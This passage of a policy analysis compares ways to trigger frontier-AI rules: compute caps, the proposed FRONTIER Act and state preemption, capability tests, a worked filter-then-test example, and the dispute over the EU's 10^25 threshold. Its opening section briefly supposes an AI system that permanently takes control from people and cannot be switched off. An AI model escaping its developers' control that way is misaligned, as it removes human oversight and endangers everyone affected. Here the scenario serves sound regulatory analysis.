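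### Prohibition and caps on training

The argument for banning superintelligence is stronger than the vague definitions in current proposals suggest. If a system could permanently take control away from people, nobody could learn from the first failure. Emergency orders and fines would be useless once the developer could no longer switch the system off. If even a small chance of that outcome is unacceptable, and tests cannot rule it out, the only reliable safeguard is not to build the system.

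In the formula, the loss L is so large that almost any probability p would justify a permanent ban. But the same reasoning would justify banning any technology that somebody can connect to a tiny chance of extinction. It also leaves out what people would lose under a ban, perhaps including medicines or defences against other catastrophes. Supporters therefore need to show that the danger is realistic rather than merely conceivable, and that a ban would reduce it. A ban in one country might do little if developers elsewhere continued, and an international ban would need checks that no regulator can yet carry out reliably.

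The practical objection to a prohibition backed by prison sentences is that it is hard to define a threshold developers can recognize before they cross it. A definition such as "exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks" doesn't provide one, and a capability test can be run only after someone has built the system. Training compute is therefore the most workable threshold for a ban that applies before training, although it is a flawed measure of danger.

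A ban on training runs above 10^27 operations would give developers a clear rule and stop the largest runs, but it would allow more capable models as training methods improved. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a run at the cap in two years would produce what takes 9×10^27 operations today. If they cut it to a tenth each year, the run would match one of 10^29 operations today. To hold abilities at the level the cap allows now, the government would have to lower it within two years to about 1.1×10^26 operations in the first case and 10^25 in the second. The EU already uses 10^25 as its threshold for extra duties, and dozens of ordinary commercial models exceed it.

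A fixed cap can therefore delay a dangerous ability but not prevent it. It would make more sense as a temporary pause with a stated purpose, such as improving safety tests, than as a permanent ban. A permanent ban is easier to justify for narrowly defined conduct with no legitimate benefit, such as knowingly giving a model to someone planning a biological attack.

### The federal bill and the state laws

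The federal duties in the FRONTIER Act are not law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026 with four other members (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One of the four, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, there was still little consensus in Congress and the president opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

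On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The bill's details could therefore change. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a separate proposal the same day. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Londono points out that any new law would also have to survive a presidential veto.

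The hardest dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. An earlier draft would have overridden state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research organization, called that draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it unchanged. LawAI wanted a narrower override of state law and somewhat stronger federal powers.

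The July bill's override of state laws has no end date. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage them, and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill does not define "new", so these states might argue that the duties already in their laws survive. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could also sue developers for breaking many of the federal rules.

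The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state could set the rule for everyone. Opponents reply that Congress should set a minimum and let states exceed it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees could report safety incidents through the bill's public channel, but not other violations, and the bill does not protect them from dismissal.

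ARI's alternative would let a company satisfy a state rule by complying with a federal one, but only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. A company would not have to write three versions of the same framework, and Illinois could keep its audits if Congress required only disclosure. For light duties, this is better than removing the state laws, because sending a report to another state adds very little to the costs of a company that spends billions on AI. The White House's argument is stronger for heavy duties, since one state's refusal to license a model or cap on training could affect people throughout the country who had no vote there.

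The July bill comes close to reversing this, because it would block the states' mildest rules and appears to leave room for their most drastic one. Its override covers disclosure, audits and incident reports for any AI model, while its own duties apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations. A state could therefore be unable to require safety reports from the developer of a small but dangerous biology model, even though no federal duty would replace them. A simple state ban on large training runs falls into none of the three areas, so on a literal reading the bill would not override it, though a court might still strike it down on other grounds.

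## Combining triggers and keeping them up to date

No single trigger handles all five test cases. The table shows whether each one would place suitable duties on the right company.

| Test case | Purpose | General-purpose model | Compute | Capability | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: assistant used for hiring against its terms | Employer only | Paperwork only | No | No | No |
| B: small model trained on a larger one's outputs | No | Paperwork only | No | Yes | If the company is large |
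| C: ability gained after training | No | Paperwork only | No | Yes, if retested | If the company is large |
| D: model kept inside the company | No | Disputed | Yes, if reported | Only with access | Yes, if the law covers internal use |
| E: open model that another company modifies | No | Original developer, rarely the modifier | Original developer | Yes, if retested | Original developer, if large |

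A capability trigger works best where the model itself is dangerous, but only a purpose trigger covers the use of AI in hiring. A legislature that wants to address both needs at least two triggers and has to decide which duties each one activates.

### What makes a good threshold

In September 2024, the month he vetoed Senate Bill 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on governing generative AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorts thresholds for foundation models into four groups. A threshold can be based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to build the model (including training compute), the model's properties (such as test results) or the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users).

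Their main advice is to match the threshold to the law's aim. A legislature could use headcount or revenue to spare start-ups, tests of the relevant ability to prevent misuse, or the number of users to address large-scale disruption. It should consider whether a threshold is practical only after finding one that fits the aim.

A developer may not know until after release whether its model meets a law's threshold, for example if the threshold is based on the number of users. By then it is too late to follow rules on choosing the training data.

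It also matters whether outsiders can check the figure that a trigger relies on. Heim and Koessler count this as an advantage of compute, but capability tests may be easier to check. An outside laboratory can rerun a test on the finished model, whereas nobody would repeat a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars just to count its operations. Bommasani and colleagues, citing earlier AI policy in New York, warn that a rule can fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them, because many then do nothing. The EU's high-risk rules could fail in the same way, since the provider describes its product's purpose and judges whether an exemption applies.

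| | Purpose | General-purpose model | Compute | Capability | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good for hiring or lending, poor for weapons | Poor, covers many ordinary models | Rough | Best for specific dangerous abilities | Rough, misses small developers |
| Earliest use | When the provider describes the product | Before training | Before training | Once a model is partly trained | At any time |
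| Cost of checking | Low for documents, high for actual use | Low | Low with training records | High | Low |
| Ease of evasion | Easy | Hard | Moderate | Moderate | Hard for the largest companies |
| Legal certainty | Low for general systems | Moderate | High | Low until officials name a test and a score | High for revenue, lower for AI spending |
| Burden on small firms | Can be heavy for users | Light but widespread | Low at 10^26, higher at 10^25 | High if everyone must test | Low |

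These ratings are judgements, and some depend on how a legislature drafts the rule. A capability trigger, for example, would give as much certainty as a compute trigger if a regulator published a fixed test, procedure and score.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against using general measures of company size as triggers. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a very influential model, and by headcount even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small. Size measures could also cover a large established company that is only experimenting with AI. California's legislature adopted a revenue test three months later, but the law's compute threshold excludes such companies.

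### A filter followed by a test

Bommasani and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, would use compute only as a first filter. An invented example shows the benefits and drawbacks of such a filter.

Suppose there are 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute threshold catches nine of the dangerous models and 31 harmless ones, so officials test 40 models. The test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time:

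- dangerous models found: 0.9 × 9 ≈ 8
- harmless models wrongly flagged: 0.1 × 31 ≈ 3

Two dangerous models go undetected, one because it is below the threshold and one because the test misses it. If officials tested all 200 models instead, they would find nine of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 19 of the 190 harmless ones.

| | Filter, then test | Test everything | Filter, plus 20 chosen models below it |
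|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 40 | 200 | 60 |
| Dangerous models found | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Dangerous models missed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless models wrongly flagged | 3 | 19 | 5 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 72% | 32% | 64% |

The filter lets through about one more dangerous model, but officials run 160 fewer tests and wrongly flag 16 fewer models. If each test costs $1 million and each wrongly flagged developer loses $10 million, the filter saves about $320 million. That is worthwhile if a missed model would cause $100 million in damage, but not if it would cause $1 billion.

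The AI Office may have too few staff to do without the filter, regardless of how the costs compare. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Each person would have one model to test with the filter and five without it.

In the last column, officials recover most of the loss by keeping the filter and also testing 20 models below it that look suspicious. Picking 20 of the 160 at random would include the dangerous one only one time in eight, so officials need some evidence to guide their choice. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), one of the outside studies that the Joint Research Centre published, suggests looking for models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. The paper proposes this mainly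 to catch false reports, but it would also draw attention to a distilled model whose developer had reported honestly.

In the EU, the legal route for such a model is designation by the Commission. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. The argument is based partly on the model's specialized inputs and outputs. But like other biology models, ESM3 may not count as general-purpose, in which case the Commission could not designate it.

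The duties can follow the same two stages. Disclosure and testing duties would apply to all 40 models above the threshold, while costly safeguards or a delay would apply only to the 11 or so flagged models. However, the test cannot correct a bad filter. If better training methods left only five of the ten dangerous models above the threshold, even a perfect test would find at most five. Officials who tested only models above the threshold might not notice the decline, because they would have no records of the others.

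Some triggers should work alongside this sequence. A hiring tool needs rules based on its use whether or not its model passed a compute filter, and a company's internal security needs rules based on the developer. The EU already combines laws in this way. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, whose trigger is the number of users. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarizes, considers that law the main framework for ChatGPT's risks to elections, minors and fundamental rights. The AI Act is still necessary because the Digital Services Act doesn't regulate how developers build or train models. Böswald recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. This seems sensible, since each team could otherwise assume that the other was dealing with a problem.

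### Choosing a new number

A compute threshold needs updating, but whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Suppose a legislature sets it at 10^25 operations and reviews it two years later. If the aim is to keep covering models with the same abilities, and the compute needed for them falls by two-thirds each year, the new threshold should be about 1.1×10^24. If the aim is to keep covering only the largest models, and their training compute grows 4.5-fold each year, the new threshold should be about 2×10^26, roughly 180 times higher.

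Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models. They add that society may learn to cope with an ability that was once dangerous, for example by using other AI models for defence. This argument is stronger for hacking, where defenders can repair software, than for pathogens, where a defence may take years to develop.

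A law can keep the number of covered models manageable by tying its compute threshold to the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would cover a median of about 15 models each year, with little change over time, though their uncertainty is wide. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations, so the threshold would now be about 5×10^25.

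Erben and colleagues warn that a moving threshold makes planning harder and gives companies a reason to disclose information strategically. For example, a company that announced a training run of 5×10^27 operations would raise the threshold to 5×10^26, which would free its own smaller models and nearly all its competitors from the duties. They lean towards continuous review by a permanent expert body, which could respond quickly to a breakthrough but would need a large staff.

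Capability tests could supply the evidence for a review. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) advocates compute thresholds as a trigger for pausing AI development. It rejects capability tests as the main trigger because they cannot cover every unknown risk, but it supports using them to adjust the compute threshold. For example, if tests showed that a model trained with 6×10^24 operations could help a novice obtain a pathogen, officials would know that a threshold of 10^25 was too high for that danger. This works only if officials also test some models below the threshold.

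### Who may change it

In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". It does so by delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The article allows changes in both directions and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computing brings more models above it and so may be a reason to raise it.

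The Commission can also update the purpose trigger. It must review the list of high-risk uses every year and may amend it, according to an FAQ on the AI Act hosted by ITM (2025).

According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), when a provider tries to rebut the presumption for one model, the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its actual or expected capabilities. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as having systemic risk from when it met the legal conditions, so a provider gains no time by making a weak case.

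A provider with a good case has to make it before there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues estimate that a provider usually knows its model will pass the threshold, and so has to notify the Commission, one to three weeks before the main training run begins. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the provider's arguments must rest on the model's capabilities. Before training, however, the provider can only compare its design with existing models. A provisional decision before training and a final one afterwards would better match the evidence available at each stage.

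The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds but not lower them. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the official would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The bill lets the official raise thresholds but not lower them, which conflicts with its own standard. The official is supposed to set each threshold so that it covers only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. If those advances made models below 10^26 operations dangerous, the standard would require a lower threshold, which the official cannot set. A reasonable argument for the restriction is that raising a threshold only relieves companies of duties, whereas lowering it imposes duties on companies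 that Congress had not covered. Congress could meet that concern by letting the official lower the compute threshold as far as a fixed minimum, say 10^25, and giving itself time to object.

Senate Bill 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The recommendations can go in either direction, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. South Korea's government can change its threshold by decree.

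Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace the measure as well as change its threshold. The AI Act comes closest of these laws to allowing this, because the Commission can add benchmarks and designate models on other grounds. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official could change the number of operations but could not switch to a capability test.

### The dispute over the EU's 10^25 threshold

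In a paper dated 20 January 2025, France asked the Commission to set a new threshold and new criteria by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. The news service MLex obtained the paper and reported on it in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). By July, France and Germany were both pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

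France has an interest in a threshold of 10^26, which would free Mistral Large 2, a French model, from the presumption of systemic risk. The argument may still be right, but it concerns industrial policy and provides no evidence that such models are safe.

Some outside experts also wanted a change, for different reasons. Bertuzzi reports that the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Act already contains a right of rebuttal, so they presumably wanted a fuller procedure. In October 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 operations. They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would use up the regulator's limited capacity. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 between August 2025 and August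 2026 were very uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007.

They were right about capacity, but a 10^26 threshold does not fit their aim of covering 10 to 20 models, since only two models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list were above it. The recommendation also assumed that training compute would keep growing faster than efficiency. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, were reportedly below 10^26, so that threshold would miss some of the models it was meant to identify.

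The right of rebuttal offers a narrower solution for old models. Because the Act's capability standard rises with the frontier, the provider of a 2023 model could now argue that its model no longer qualifies. The Commission could speed this up by announcing a benchmark score below which it would normally accept the argument. This would remove older models from the category but keep new, more capable models of the same size.

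The Commission has moved slowly. It planned to brief the member states about an update on 18 September 2025. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in February 2026 listed the review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year but the criteria for systemic risk as an item to set aside. It was unclear whether that ruled out work on the criteria during the year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026.

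The February priorities seem to be in the wrong order. If the Commission raised the threshold before settling on benchmarks, capable models between 10^25 and 10^26 would lose the automatic presumption, and their providers would have no clear test for whether they still owed the duties.

### A model between the thresholds

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B falls between the European and American thresholds. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues puts its training compute at 4.06×10^25 operations, about 6 percent more than the simple formula gives, but the difference has no legal effect. The table shows the position of a new model trained with 4×10^25 operations.

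| Law or bill | Position at 4×10^25 operations |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to have systemic risk: the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| EU AI Act with a threshold of 10^26 | Only the basic duties for general-purpose models, unless the model meets the capability condition or the Commission designates it |
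| California, and New York from January 2027 | Not a frontier model |
| South Korea | Below the threshold for the safety duties |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Not a frontier model |

The same developer can therefore owe a full assessment of systemic risk under EU law and no report under California law. Falling below the California threshold does not necessarily protect the developer in court, however. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that judges could treat a large amount of training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable, even if no statute sets a threshold. This would matter if someone sued the developer after an accident, but it would not require any tests beforehand.

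Setting the same threshold everywhere would not remove the mismatch. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the AI Act, which found that California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct European counterparts. A company could cross the same threshold in both places and still have to report different events in each.

How much the European duties help people elsewhere depends on whether a developer complies by changing the model or only its documents. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. The first is that a company can sell the same model worldwide and give the full risk assessment only to its European customers, since separate paperwork costs little. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would cost too much and the Code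 becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it. The first argument is stronger for reports and summaries, and the second for measures such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or protecting its weights from theft. A developer could also keep its model off the European market.

Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. None of the other nineteen imposes a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26 operations, a developer that trained a model with 4×10^25 might therefore have no automatic legal duty in any of the twenty to test it for catastrophic risks.
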